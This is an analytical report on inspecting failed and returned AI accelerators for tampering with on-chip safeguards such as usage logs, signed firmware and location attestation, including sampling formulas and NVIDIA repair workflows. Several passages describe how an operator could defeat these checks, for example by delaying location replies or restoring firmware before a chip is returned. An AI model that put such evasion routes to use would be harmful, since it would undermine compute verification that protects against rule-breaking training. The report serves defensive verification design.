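# Using routine repairs and returns of AI chips to inspect for tampering

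## Why inspect AI chips for tampering, and why start with the broken ones?

An AI accelerator is a specialised processor, such as NVIDIA's H100 data-center GPU or Google's TPUs, on which developers train and run AI models. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips working together for weeks or months, which gives governments something concrete to check. Software is easy to copy and hide, but accelerators are physical objects with serial numbers, made by a few manufacturers and kept in large numbers in data centers.

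Many proposals for enforcing rules on AI, from US export controls to possible international treaties, rely on safeguards built into the chips. A safeguard is of little use if the chip's owner can secretly disable it. Tampering means altering a chip, its circuit board or its firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware) so that a required safeguard no longer works or gives false reports. The operator is the company or state that runs the data center and might tamper with the chips. The verifier, which could be a regulator, a rival government or an international agency, wants assurance that no one has tampered with them.

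A verifier's inspectors could examine some of the chips directly. Most proposals have them choose chips at random and take them out of working servers. Data centers already routinely remove failing accelerators and send many back for repair or replacement, so inspectors could examine those instead. This would be convenient, but it is much less clear how much the verifier would learn about the chips still in the racks.

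### The safeguards on the chip

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) presents an early and detailed design for usage logs that would let a verifier find out whether an operator had carried out a large training run that broke agreed rules. At random moments, the firmware on each chip would briefly pause the work, copy the part of the neural network then held in the chip's memory, and compute a hash of it, which is a short fingerprint that in practice matches only that data. The firmware would store the hash where the operator could not change it, and the operator would later have to produce training records that accounted for it.

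Such a log can be trusted only if the firmware that writes it can be trusted, so Shavit's design also needs signed firmware. The chip would run only firmware carrying the chipmaker's cryptographic signature, and the chipmaker would sign only versions that keep the log. The chip might also have to reject older signed versions that don't keep the log. NVIDIA has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its GPUs. A related feature, remote attestation, lets a chip use a secret key in its hardware to prove its identity, or which firmware it is running, to a distant party.

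Location checks build on attestation. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a version in which a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the authenticated reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means that the chip cannot be far away. Developers have built a rudimentary prototype for the H100, and NVIDIA has confirmed that it is working on the technology. However, an operator could slow the replies to make the chip's position less certain, or use very fast private fibre links to make the chip seem closer to a landmark than it is.

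Physical packaging is meant to protect all of this. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) distinguishes tamper evidence, which makes physical interference detectable afterwards, from tamper responsiveness, which triggers an automatic reaction such as erasing the chip's secrets. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes an enclosure that does both. Circuitry derives an encryption key from the enclosure's physical properties, so damaging the enclosure makes the data inside inaccessible. While the device is running, the same circuitry monitors for intrusion and deletes the key if it detects any. Fitting such an enclosure to an AI accelerator is hard because the chip needs heavy cooling and very fast connections to neighbouring chips, and both have to pass through the enclosure.

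### Why look for tampering afterwards

All of these safeguards must work inside a building the operator controls. Shavit notes that hardware security specialists generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine both its attestation and its signed-firmware check. An operator could take a few chips to a laboratory, ruin several while learning how to defeat the safeguard, and then apply the method to many more. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* identifies places to interfere other than the processor: the links between an accelerator and the rest of the system, and the separate pieces of silicon within the accelerator.

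Hardware can also be reworked in bulk. The same paper mentions reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for data-center AI work, though those workshops were not defeating safeguards.

Better engineering may eventually narrow the gap, but in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect operators to be able to get around both on-chip safeguards and external monitoring devices until research makes substantial progress. Manufacturers had also already sold hundreds of thousands of chips when Shavit wrote, and many of them lacked the security features that the logging scheme needs.

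A verifier that cannot prevent tampering may still be able to detect it. Shavit argues that most attacks on hardware damage the chip in ways that are hard to hide from a later inspection, particularly if the packaging is tamper-evident. The operator must then defeat the safeguard without leaving a trace on any chip that an inspector might ask to see. This matters most against what Shavit calls a "covert adversary", an operator that would like to break the rules but will do so only if it can still appear to comply. A good chance of getting caught may be enough to deter such an operator.

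The argument depends heavily on Shavit's claim about visible damage, which Shavit does not test on accelerators. The claim is more convincing for attacks that involve opening a package or soldering a board than for attacks that only replace firmware, which may leave no physical mark.

### A random sample, named by serial number

Inspecting every chip would be extremely expensive, and Shavit's scheme requires only a sample. The verifier picks serial numbers at random from its list of all the chips the operator owns, then asks for those chips. Inspectors can go to the data center, or the operator can remove sensitive parts such as storage and ship the chips to a neutral site. Shavit expected security-conscious operators to prefer shipping, because it keeps inspectors out of the building. The inspectors confirm each chip's serial number, read its logs and look for tampering. If an operator refuses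 to hand over a chip, the verifier has reason to be suspicious.

In the same year, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) described much the same procedure, drawn from the history of nuclear inspections. Inspectors would carry out "tampering detection inspections" at data centers and storage sites, sometimes soon after a chip leaves production. They would specify a random sample of chips by unique identifier, often at short notice and at unpredictable times. Video surveillance and human informants would provide further chances to catch a violation. Baker called the whole system "not a policy suggestion" and used it to show that a verifier could assemble reliable checks on AI chips mainly from methods that states had already accepted for nuclear weapons and materials.

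How many chips does the verifier need? Take an invented operator with 100,000 accelerators, 1,000 of which it has tampered with. The tampered share, p, is then 1%. A chip drawn at random has a 99% chance of being clean, and two such chips have a chance of 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, of both being clean. For n chips the chance that all are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one is a tampered chip is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the verifier wants that chance to reach some level P, the number of chips to inspect is

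n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to the next whole number. With p = 1% and P = 95%, n is 299. (Shavit's full formula has extra terms, for instance for the possibility that a chip used in a forbidden run recorded no evidence of it.)

The total number of chips does not appear in the rule. An operator with a million accelerators, 10,000 of them tampered with, would also face 299 inspections. What drives the cost is how rare the tampering is:

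| Tampered share (p) | Wanted chance of detection (P) | Chips to inspect (n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 230 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 1% | 99% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |

Baker's own estimate is at the far end of this scale. Baker supposed a future world with 2.5 billion relevant chips, in which a serious violation would need only 10,000 to 100,000 of them. Inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detection. Sampling therefore works well only against an operator that has to tamper with a sizeable fraction of its chips to gain anything.

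The rule also assumes that inspectors recognise every tampered chip they examine, and that every chip the operator owns is equally likely to be sampled. If inspectors miss half of the tampered chips, the effective tampered share falls to 0.5% and the sample has to grow from 299 to 598.

### What later reports did with the idea

Papers since 2023 have continued to propose random checks, but mostly to find missing chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for example, proposes random audits of a chip register to detect chips diverted to unauthorized buyers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) comes closer to addressing tampering. It suggests cameras inside data centers to ensure that no one removes, adds or modifies chips to get around the rules, and jointly monitored gates for all hardware entering or leaving, including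 chips sent for repair.

Baker and colleagues' 2025 report divides verification into six layers: security features on the chip, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. It does not include periodic physical inspection of a sample of chips as a separate layer. The report does discuss hardware backdoors, and it lists how to check a scanned chip layout against its intended design as an unsolved problem. Such a check would help against a supplier the verifier does not trust, which is a different problem from an operator altering a sound chip after delivery.

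US legislation also emphasises where chips are. According to the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on 26 March 2026 to send the full House a bill that would have the Commerce Department require exporters to adopt security mechanisms, which could include on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. The bill was not yet law in early December, when the chair of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

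### The chips that are already on their way out

The repair flow is the path a chip takes from fault report, through removal and replacement, to repair, reuse or scrap. Inspectors would work somewhere along that path and examine the chips that come through.

Removing a healthy accelerator from a server interrupts its work, whereas a failed one has to come out anyway. If the failed one is going back to the supplier, it will also leave the building, so inspectors may never need to enter. There also seem to be enough failed accelerators to inspect. If the invented operator removes 5,000 of its 100,000 accelerators as faulty each year, that is more than sixteen times the 299 needed under the sampling rule. Real replacement rates can be much lower. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in which staff physically replaced about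 0.45% a year. Even at that rate, the invented operator would send out 450 chips a year, which is still more than 299.

Declared-faulty chips are not a random sample. They are the chips that the operator reports as failed, whether or not they have, and the operator can just as easily leave a chip unreported. If it keeps all 1,000 tampered chips out of the repair flow, inspectors could examine 5,000 chips a year, find them all clean, and learn nothing about the tampered ones. Even an honest operator's broken chips may differ from its working ones, for example because they are older or ran hotter. This is selection bias, and inspecting more declared-faulty chips does not remove it.

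No published design appears to work out how a verifier could use the repair flow to look for tampering. The closest is the "random return request" proposed by Avellar and Grunewald. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, would pick serial numbers at random from a register and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Avellar and Grunewald don't propose examining failed chips, and mention repairs only to argue that the burden would be small, because data centers already have procedures for replacing failed chips and a few extra removals should not be much trouble. The bureau could also lend the owner a replacement while it has the chip.

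The purpose also differs. A prompt return shows that the chip was probably still in the authorised country, and staff would mainly check that it is the right chip rather than a replica or another chip with a switched serial number. This check guards against the kind of deception alleged in a 2026 indictment that Avellar and Grunewald discuss. US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China, in a scheme that used dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers to fool inspectors. Signs of tampering on a returned chip would trigger further investigation, but the proposal has no procedure for looking inside a chip that carries the right number and came from the right place.

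Anyone designing a repair-based inspection scheme therefore has to combine several sources. Shavit and Baker provide the reason for inspecting and the sampling calculations, and Avellar and Grunewald provide a way to call in chips at short notice. Data on how often accelerators fail, and what happens to them afterward, has to come from the operators of large clusters.

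## What happens to an accelerator when it fails?

NVIDIA and the companies that build servers around its chips describe most of the repair flow in public support manuals. Suppose one of the invented operator's accelerators, an NVIDIA GPU, starts producing memory errors during a training run. The GPU may return to service the same day or leave the building permanently.

### From error message to support case

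The first sign of a failure is often a line in the server's log. NVIDIA's driver gives each kind of fault a number, called an Xid code, and the *GPU Debug Guidelines* (NVIDIA, 2026) list the common codes and what to do about each. Code 48 reports a memory error that the chip's error correction can detect but not repair. Code 79 means the server can no longer find the GPU. Some codes don't necessarily mean the hardware is broken. Code 13, for example, can come from a bug in the user's program.

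Next, the operator takes the server out of use, which large clusters can automate. NVIDIA's manual for Mission Control, its software for running such clusters, describes health checks that can run before and after each job, and others that run every five minutes. If a server fails the check before a job, the software "drains" it (gives it no more work) and puts the job back in the queue.

A recovery program then looks for drained servers and tries to fix them. If a server doesn't respond, the program checks for a coolant leak. A leak leads straight to a support ticket. If there is no leak, the program turns the power off and on again. If the server does respond, the program resets the GPU or reboots the server, depending on the fault. It then runs a set of tests, including a demanding linear-algebra benchmark, and returns the server to service if it passes. Many faults are probably fixed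 at this stage without anyone removing a part, so an inspector would have nothing to examine.

If the tests fail, the program gathers diagnostic logs into a single package and opens a support ticket, provided the customer has signed up for that service. Two of the diagnostic tools run only if the operator has installed them.

Faulty motherboards, slots and power supplies often make a working GPU look dead, according to *GPU Hardware Failure*, a summary by the server builder Exxact of its own support cases. NVIDIA's *RMA Process* (2023), a guide for plug-in GPU cards, therefore asks customers for evidence that the card is at fault. They should send a general system report and the log from the Field Diagnostic, NVIDIA's own hardware test. If the card passes that test, or the fault prevents the test from running, NVIDIA asks them to show that the fault is in the card by reseating it, trying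 a known good card in its place, and putting the suspect card in a different server. NVIDIA also asks how to reproduce the fault and whether the card has any obvious physical damage.

The 2026 guidelines keep the Field Diagnostic as the authoritative test, usually required for a return, but refer the customer to the server's maker for instructions on when and how to run it. All of this testing takes place on the operator's premises, and the supplier normally gets its first view of the fault from files the operator sends.

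### Memory repairs that avoid a return

The memory errors in this example might not lead to a return. A data-center GPU uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that the manufacturer mounts beside the processor in the same package. Thousands of tiny connections join the stacks to the processor. A technician can swap an ordinary server's memory module in minutes, but replacing an HBM stack would require taking the package apart with factory equipment. If the memory is beyond repair, the whole GPU has to be replaced.

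NVIDIA delays that point by building in spare memory. According to NVIDIA's *Row Remapping*, the GPU can redirect up to 512 faulty rows of memory to spare rows. Each change takes effect after a reset and lasts for the life of the chip. NVIDIA's *RMA Policy* gives the current limits. The GPU raises a failure flag when an uncorrectable error calls for another remapping and any of these is true:

- The affected bank (a subdivision of the memory) already has eight rows remapped for such errors.
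- The GPU has already remapped the affected row.
- The GPU has already made 512 remappings in total.

The GPU qualifies for return once the Field Diagnostic confirms the flag. Errors in the processor's on-chip cache memory have separate limits. In Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100, a third remapping attempt in one bank triggers a switch to a spare memory channel, if the chip has one left.

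On some GPUs of the H100's generation, the diagnostics run before a return can permanently disable a faulty memory channel by programming fuses in the chip, and the GPU then keeps working. NVIDIA introduced this repair partly to reduce unnecessary returns, but it also changes the hardware measurements that the chip reports during remote attestation. NVIDIA warned customers that several older driver versions might reject a repaired GPU, and that this did not indicate a security breach. A verifier relying on attestation would need up-to-date reference values, or it could mistake a legitimate repair for tampering.

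### Approval and advance replacement

If the Field Diagnostic confirms that the GPU has run out of usable spares, the company the operator contacts depends on who sold the server. NVIDIA supports its own DGX servers directly, but the operator of a Dell or Lenovo server normally goes to that company. One NVIDIA support package includes troubleshooting for GPUs from the H100 to the GB300, but its return service covers only networking equipment (NVIDIA, 2025). Failed NVIDIA chips therefore don't all arrive at one NVIDIA depot, and an inspection scheme would need the cooperation of several companies.

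Under NVIDIA's enterprise support guide, a customer can get formal approval to return a part (an RMA) only after a support engineer confirms that the customer has a valid support contract and, through troubleshooting, that the part needs to be returned. NVIDIA's support records include product details and, where applicable, serial numbers, and customers must tell NVIDIA when they move equipment to another site. A verifier with its own chip register could compare it with NVIDIA's records.

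The new part usually arrives before the old one leaves. The standard support contract for DGX systems includes this arrangement, called advance replacement, with delivery on the next business day in most places, according to NVIDIA's March 2026 data sheet. NVIDIA's *Value Add Support Services* offers a faster option, which replaces faulty hardware within four hours and draws on more than 50 service centers. DGX customers can also buy spares to keep on site.

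The customer then has 10 days from the arrival of the new part to ship the old one. During that time, an inspector could examine the old chip without delaying any computing work, because the customer has already replaced it. But the customer could also use that time to tamper with the chip.

NVIDIA's *References and Guidelines* also describes a "factory RMA" for networking hardware under its basic warranty, in which NVIDIA sends a replacement only after it receives the faulty item. Under advance replacement, NVIDIA pays for shipping both ways if the customer uses an approved carrier and the goods have export clearance. The clearance requirement could matter for chips in a country subject to export controls.

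### What the technician takes out

Customers can replace many parts of a DGX server themselves, but apparently not the GPUs. For the DGX H100 and H200, NVIDIA's list of customer-replaceable parts includes fans, power supplies, drives and ordinary memory modules. For the newer DGX GB200, NVIDIA (2025) lists only power supplies, their management modules and cache drives. Standard DGX support includes a visit from an engineer to replace other parts, so someone from outside the operator may already be present when a GPU is removed.

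The amount of hardware removed along with a failed chip depends on the system. On some H100 and H200 servers, technicians can remove a single GPU. Dell, for example, has technicians swap individual H100 modules. Lenovo's *Remove an H100/H200 GPU and heat sink module* calls for a trained technician, two people and a lift that can support 181 kg, because the whole GPU section has to slide out of the server first. Lenovo treats the GPU and its heat sink as one part and tells technicians not to separate them. An inspector would therefore receive a chip with its upper surface covered and would need permission to remove the heat sink.

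For the older A100, by contrast, Dell tells technicians to leave the GPUs attached to their circuit board, because the replacement board comes with eight new GPUs. Technicians can also lift out the entire GPU board with the newer B200, and Lenovo's *Remove the B200 GPU complex* tells them to leave the lifting handles attached if the board is going back under an RMA.

In NVIDIA's latest rack-sized systems, the replaceable unit is a compute tray, a thin server that slides into the rack. The GB300 system that Lenovo Press describes has 72 GPUs in one rack, four in each of 18 trays. Lenovo's *Hardware replacement procedures* also reserves tray replacement for trained technicians.

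Replacing larger units would give the inspector extra chips. If one GPU on an eight-GPU A100 board fails, the other seven leave the building with it, even though they may be working normally. They are still not a random sample, but the operator has to give up all eight to get one replaced, including any it has tampered with.

Replacing a tray also removes some of the evidence it holds. In NVIDIA's replacement procedure for the GB300, the technician moves the boot and cache drives, two management controllers and the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) from the old tray to the new one. A management controller is a separate small computer that monitors the server, and a TPM is a small security chip that stores cryptographic keys. Lenovo's *Compute tray problems* explains how to download a tray's hardware inventory, event log and sensor readings from its controller, as long as the controller still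 responds. After the move, the old tray still has its GPUs but probably not much of its recorded history. A verifier that identified servers by their TPMs could also mistake the new tray for the old one.

### Parts that the customer keeps

Some customers cannot return a failed part because it might still contain sensitive data. NVIDIA sells them media retention services, which let them keep the faulty part and still get a replacement. NVIDIA's *Media Retention Services* (2023) describes two versions for DGX A100 and H100 systems, one that covers only solid-state drives and one that covers defective "media" in every component.

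NVIDIA's data sheet does not make clear whether a GPU counts as media because of the memory in its package. However, NVIDIA's *Media Retention Service Programs Datasheet* (2018) let customers upgrading an early DGX server keep the entire tray of old GPUs for security reasons. The March 2026 data sheet also refers broadly to customers retaining "products" during an RMA.

Operators have less technical reason to keep a failed GPU than a failed drive, because HBM loses its contents soon after the power goes off. Still, an operator that handles military or medical data may forbid any memory from leaving its site. If an operator keeps a failed chip under a contract that allows it to do so, the chip never reaches the supplier's depot, whether the operator wants to protect data or avoid inspection.

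### Repair, reuse or scrap

When a failed part does go back, the supplier may investigate it. In its 2023 guide, NVIDIA says it asks customers for so much information so that it can reproduce the failure and find the root cause, which helps it improve its products. This investigation, called failure analysis, is when specialists are most likely to open a chip, but they are looking for defects and may have no reason to notice a modified safeguard.

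Some hardware then returns to service. NVIDIA's instructions for installing a tray after an RMA cover both new trays, whose network addresses the operator has to register, and repaired trays, which keep their old addresses. The supplier may also send a repaired part to a different customer. NVIDIA's warranty for its DGX Spark desktop computer allows it to supply refurbished parts as replacements, though that warranty does not apply to data-center systems. There appear to be no public figures on how many returned accelerators NVIDIA or the server makers repair, reuse or scrap.

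### Cloud companies and in-house chips

Large cloud companies run more of this process themselves. Microsoft Research's *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of 2,144 accelerators of a newly introduced type. When a server fails, software isolates it, passes it to the internal repair systems of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and tests it before returning it to use. The time this takes fell from about 116 hours to 12. A depot could not receive, repair and return a chip in 12 hours, so the repairs must depend on spare parts or on-site fixes. Failed chips may then wait in the cloud company's own storeroom.

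The Microsoft team also found that new hardware can fail without a clear error code, for example when a server hangs, and engineers then have to work through the logs by hand. An inspector would have more difficulty checking whether a chip had really failed with a new design than with an established NVIDIA GPU, for which operators have fairly standard tests. Meta's published health checks include *row_remap*, which looks for pending or failed memory remappings and treats them as defects that call for a reset or a replacement.

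Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, and there seems to be no public account of where they go after they fail. When a TPU fails in one of Google's own data centers, Google reports the fault and may also approve the replacement and analyse the failed chip. If so, a verifier could not count on an independent supplier to have handled the chip or kept a record of it.

### Where an inspector could stand

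There are five places along the repair flow where an inspector could examine a chip:

| Place | What an inspector could examine | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from the rack | The chip in its server, with its cables, drives and management controllers, plus live readings if the server still runs | Advance notice of the repair, and access to the data hall |
| Loading dock | The packed unit, its serial number and the return paperwork | The drives, management controllers and TPM, if the unit is a tray |
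| Supplier's depot | The unit on a test bench, with the logs from the support case | Parts that the customer kept or repaired in-house |
| Failure laboratory | X-ray images, the opened package and the silicon inside | All the units that the supplier chose not to analyse |
| Scrapping | Serial numbers of chips leaving use for good, and chips that inspectors can cut open freely | The original server, the logs and any returned part that the supplier reused |

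An inspector at the rack would see the most, but would have to enter the data center, which inspecting returned chips was meant to avoid. Inspection at the loading dock is less intrusive, and it fits the proposal in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* for jointly monitored gates that all hardware must pass through. But by then the operator may have had the chip to itself for up to 10 days, and could have replaced altered firmware with the original or put the right serial number on a different chip. An inspector at the depot has the same problem, but can also compare the unit with the logs the operator submitted and with similar units from other customers.

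Scrapping becomes more important as chips age. A new DGX system comes with three years of support, which the customer can extend, and NVIDIA typically services a product for five years after sales end. An operator whose support has ended has no reason to send a failed accelerator back. If the operator sends it straight to a recycler, it can be inspected only at the data center or at the recycler's site.

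## How many chips would repairs bring to an inspector?

Published failure rates for AI chips range from less than 1% a year to more than 20%. Most of that gap comes from differences in what people count. Operators mainly worry about lost computing time, so they publish figures on errors and interrupted work. An inspector would see only the chips removed from servers, and very few operators publish that number.

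People often confuse four kinds of event:

- An error is an entry in a log, such as Xid code 48 for an uncorrectable memory error. One bad chip can log thousands of them.
- A job interruption happens when a program stops before it has finished. The cause could be a chip, but also a network cable or a bug.
- A server repair begins when the operator takes a whole server out of use to fix it. The fault may be in a power supply or an ordinary memory module, with every accelerator in good order.
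- A chip replacement happens when someone takes an accelerator out and puts another in its place. Only this brings a chip to an inspector.

*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical incident on Delta, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. On 6 November 2024, one of Delta's H100s hit an uncorrectable memory error, which ended a user's job. Staff had to drain and reset the server so that the chip could switch to spare memory, and about 19 hours passed before the server accepted new jobs. The incident produced no chip for an inspector to examine.

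### From errors to replaced chips on one system

Avellar and Grunewald cite a study by the Delta team for their replacement rate. The team followed 448 A100s for 895 days, from October 2022 to March 2025, and 608 H100s for the last 146 of those days.

Across both groups, the team counted 16,642 serious errors. If a GPU logged the same error again within five seconds, the team treated the two as one. Nearly two thirds were memory-management errors, which a mistake in a user's program can also cause. The team also found 3,359 jobs that failed within 20 seconds of a GPU error. Over the same period, staff replaced six GPUs, about one for every 2,800 errors. Four were A100s that would not start up, and two were H100s with uncorrectable memory errors and failed row remappings.

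To turn six replacements into a yearly rate, divide them by the number of GPU-years, which is the number of GPUs multiplied by the years of observation:

- A100: 4 / (448 × 895/365) = 4 / 1,099, or about 0.36% a year
- H100: 2 / (608 × 146/365) = 2 / 243, or about 0.82% a year
- Both together: 6 / 1,342, or about 0.45% a year

The estimate rests on only six cases, so it is very uncertain. Even if both kinds of GPU fail at the same underlying rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 0.16% to 0.97%. For the invented operator, that means about 160 to 970 replaced chips a year, with a central estimate of 450.

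Delta's chips may also be under less strain than a large AI company's. Its A100s were busy about 51% of the time on average and its H100s about 41%, and roughly three quarters of the jobs used a single GPU. The system is liquid-cooled, with average GPU temperatures of 40°C or less. The count also leaves out any chips that staff replaced while testing the system before normal operation.

Delta had unusually few memory errors as well. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors*, compared logs from 10,693 GPUs in three supercomputers, covering 259 to 388 days at each. The rate of uncorrectable double-bit errors on Polaris, at Argonne National Laboratory, was more than 2,500 times the rate on Delta, which makes Delta a weak basis for predicting what happens elsewhere. The difference in how many chips needed replacing need not have been as large,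 because most of the errors came in bursts and fewer than 0.53% of the GPUs on any of the three systems had a double-bit error at all.

### What the larger figures count

*ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeats a widely cited IBM figure that 2–5% of servers have hardware failures each month. TheQuoted figure originally comes from *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (Gershon, Seelam and colleagues, 2024), which reports that about 2% of the servers in IBM's Vela cluster crashed each month on average over two years, with a worst case of 5%.

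Crashes only roughly indicate how many chips were replaced. The main cause of crashes was failure of the board that holds a server's GPUs, followed by failures in the links between GPUs. In both cases the GPU system had to leave the cluster, and the vendor usually fixed or replaced it. But some crashes came from ordinary memory modules, which IBM's own staff could swap. The crash figure also misses some failed GPUs, because IBM counted faults that left the server running separately.

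IBM's crash rate isn't enough to work out how many chips an operator would replace. Suppose the invented operator's 100,000 GPUs are in eight-GPU servers like IBM's. At IBM's rate of 2% a month, its 12,500 servers would have 3,000 crashes a year. If every crash led to one new GPU, 3,000 chips would be replaced each year, or 3%. If every crash led to a new eight-GPU board, 24,000 would be replaced, or 24%. If every crash came from a memory module, no chips would be replaced.

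*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the GPU cluster management software company Lablup, covers newer hardware. It reports 17 failure events in 55 days on a cluster of 504 B200s that was training a large language model. Ten of the events had an Xid code. Five of those involved the links between GPUs, two were memory errors, two were GPUs that the server could no longer find, and one was a GPU control processor that stopped responding. The recommended first response to each of these codes is to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the server. Some of the GPUs may have needed replacing later, but the 17 events were counted whether or not that happened.

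An older and better-known example is Meta's training of Llama 3 405B. According to Lablup, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s, and attributed most of them to hardware. Because a single fault could stop every chip working on the job, the count is much more informative about training at that scale than about repairs. Lablup also cites an estimate by Erben and colleagues that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes. At that rate, the invented operator, which also has 100,000 GPUs, would have about 17,500 failures a year, but at Delta's rate it would replace only 450 chips.

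| Event | Source | Fleet and period | Count | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious GPU errors | Cui and colleagues | 448 A100s for 895 days, 608 H100s for 146 days | 16,642 | 1,240 per 100 GPUs |
| Jobs that failed after a GPU error | Cui and colleagues | Same | 3,359 | 250 per 100 GPUs |
| Interruptions of one training run | Meta, reported by Lablup | Up to 16,384 H100s for 54 days | 419 | At least 17 per 100 GPUs |
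| Failure events of all kinds | Lablup | 504 B200s for 55 days | 17 | 22 per 100 GPUs |
| Server crashes | Gershon and colleagues | IBM's Vela cluster for two years | About 2% a month | 24 per 100 servers |
| GPU replacements | Cui and colleagues | Same as the first two rows | 6 | 0.45 per 100 GPUs |

Maintenance tickets lie somewhere between failure events and repairs. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers tickets from a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs. About 41% of the tickets were for hardware faults, 13% for problems with the building or its environment, and 46% for software. A verifier that treated every ticket as a failed chip would be wrong more than half the time, and even the hardware tickets include faults outside the GPU. These are shares of tickets, so they don't give a yearly failure rate.

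The same team built a system that predicts GPU faults from temperature, power and error readings. When it caught a fault in tests, it typically did so 17 to 36 hours ahead, depending on the type of fault. ByteDance now uses a version that predicts failed memory remappings, and 80% of that version's alerts have been correct. If such systems spread, operators might pull chips before they fail, which would add some healthy chips to the repair flow. An inspector could also get a day's notice of a removal, but an operator trying to hide tampering would get the same notice.

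### Is 5% a year reasonable?

The invented operator removes 5% of its chips as faulty each year. That is about eleven times the rate on Delta, and no published count of replaced accelerators appears to support it directly. It is still possible, because a newer, busier or less reliable fleet could have a much higher rate than Delta, and IBM's crash figure does not rule this out.

Repairs would also bring an inspector more chips if technicians replaced larger units. If they replaced a whole eight-GPU board for each failed GPU, as Dell has them do for the A100, Delta's 0.45% would become about 3.6% of all chips. With four-GPU trays, it would be about 1.8%. However, inspecting the additional chips would add little if the operator tampered with whole servers at a time, because all the chips on a board would then be in the same condition.

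It seems best to treat 5,000 chips a year as a favourable case and 450 as a cautious one.

### How many chips Shavit's scheme needs

The basic sampling rule is about finding a chip that the operator has tampered with. Shavit's full equation answers a related question: how many chips must inspectors examine to find one that took part in a forbidden training run and still holds a record of it? With P for the wanted chance of detection, as before, the equation in Shavit is:

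s ≥ [ ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − (H / (a·T·C)) · (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ))) ] · (Tₘ / T)

The symbols are:

- s: the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period
- Tₘ: the length of a monitoring period, in days
- C: the number of chips the operator owns
- H: the size of the training run, in arithmetic operations
- a: the number of operations one chip can do in a day
- T: the length of the training run, in days
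- f: the average number of snapshots of its memory that each chip logs per day

The fraction H / (a·T·C) is the share of the operator's chips that the run needs. A run of H operations takes H/a chip-days, so completing it in T days takes H/(a·T) of the operator's C chips. This share corresponds to the tampered share p in the basic rule.

The next factor, 1 − e^(−f·Tₘ), is the chance that a chip in the run logged at least one snapshot during the monitoring period. Because the snapshots come at random times, some chips will log none. If a chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average and the monitoring period is 30 days, the chance is 1 − e^(−3), or about 95%.

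The last factor, Tₘ/T, accounts for runs that last longer than one monitoring period. Inspectors get several chances to catch such a run, so they can examine fewer chips each time. Shavit calculates that using fewer chips for longer would improve an operator's chance of escape by less than 5%.

Snapshots from the first H operations can't prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped there and stayed within the rules. The guarantee therefore applies to runs of at least 2H operations. A verifier that wants to catch smaller violations can set H lower and inspect more chips.

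Shavit's table gives the number of inspections per year for several training runs, including these:

| Training run | Operations | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| Projected 280-billion-parameter model | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected 1-trillion-parameter model | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

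These numbers rest on assumptions from 2023. Each chip is an H100 that performs a constant 10¹⁵ operations per second and logs a snapshot every ten days on average. The verifier wants a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days. A run of about 10²⁵ operations completed in 30 days would occupy around 3,800 of the operator's 100,000 chips. A run of about 10²⁶ would occupy 49,000, nearly half of them, which is why so few inspections are enough to catch it.

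The printed numbers appear to come from a simplified form of the equation that replaces ln(1 − x) with −x, a close approximation when x is small. The exact equation gives about 758 inspections instead of 771, and about 45 instead of 60, so the table overstates the number needed, which is the safer error.

Real training runs never use a chip's full speed, so they need more chips than Shavit assumes and are easier to catch. But if each chip were twice as fast, a run of the same size would need half as many, and the verifier would have to inspect about twice as many chips to find one used in the run.

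### Comparing supply with need

Suppose for the moment that declared-faulty chips were as good as a random sample. The favourable and cautious estimates of the repair flow would then compare with the verifier's needs as follows:

| What the verifier wants to catch | Chips needed a year | Are 5,000 enough? | Are 450 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with 1% of chips, checked once a year (95% chance) | 299 | Yes | Yes |
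| Tampering with 1% of chips, checked every month (95%) | 3,588 | Yes | No |
| Tampering with 0.1% of chips, checked once a year (95%) | 2,995 | Yes | No |
| A run of about 10²⁶ operations within 30 days (90%) | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| A run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days (90%) | 771 | Yes | No |
| A run the size of GPT-3's within 30 days (90%) | 24,300 | No | No |

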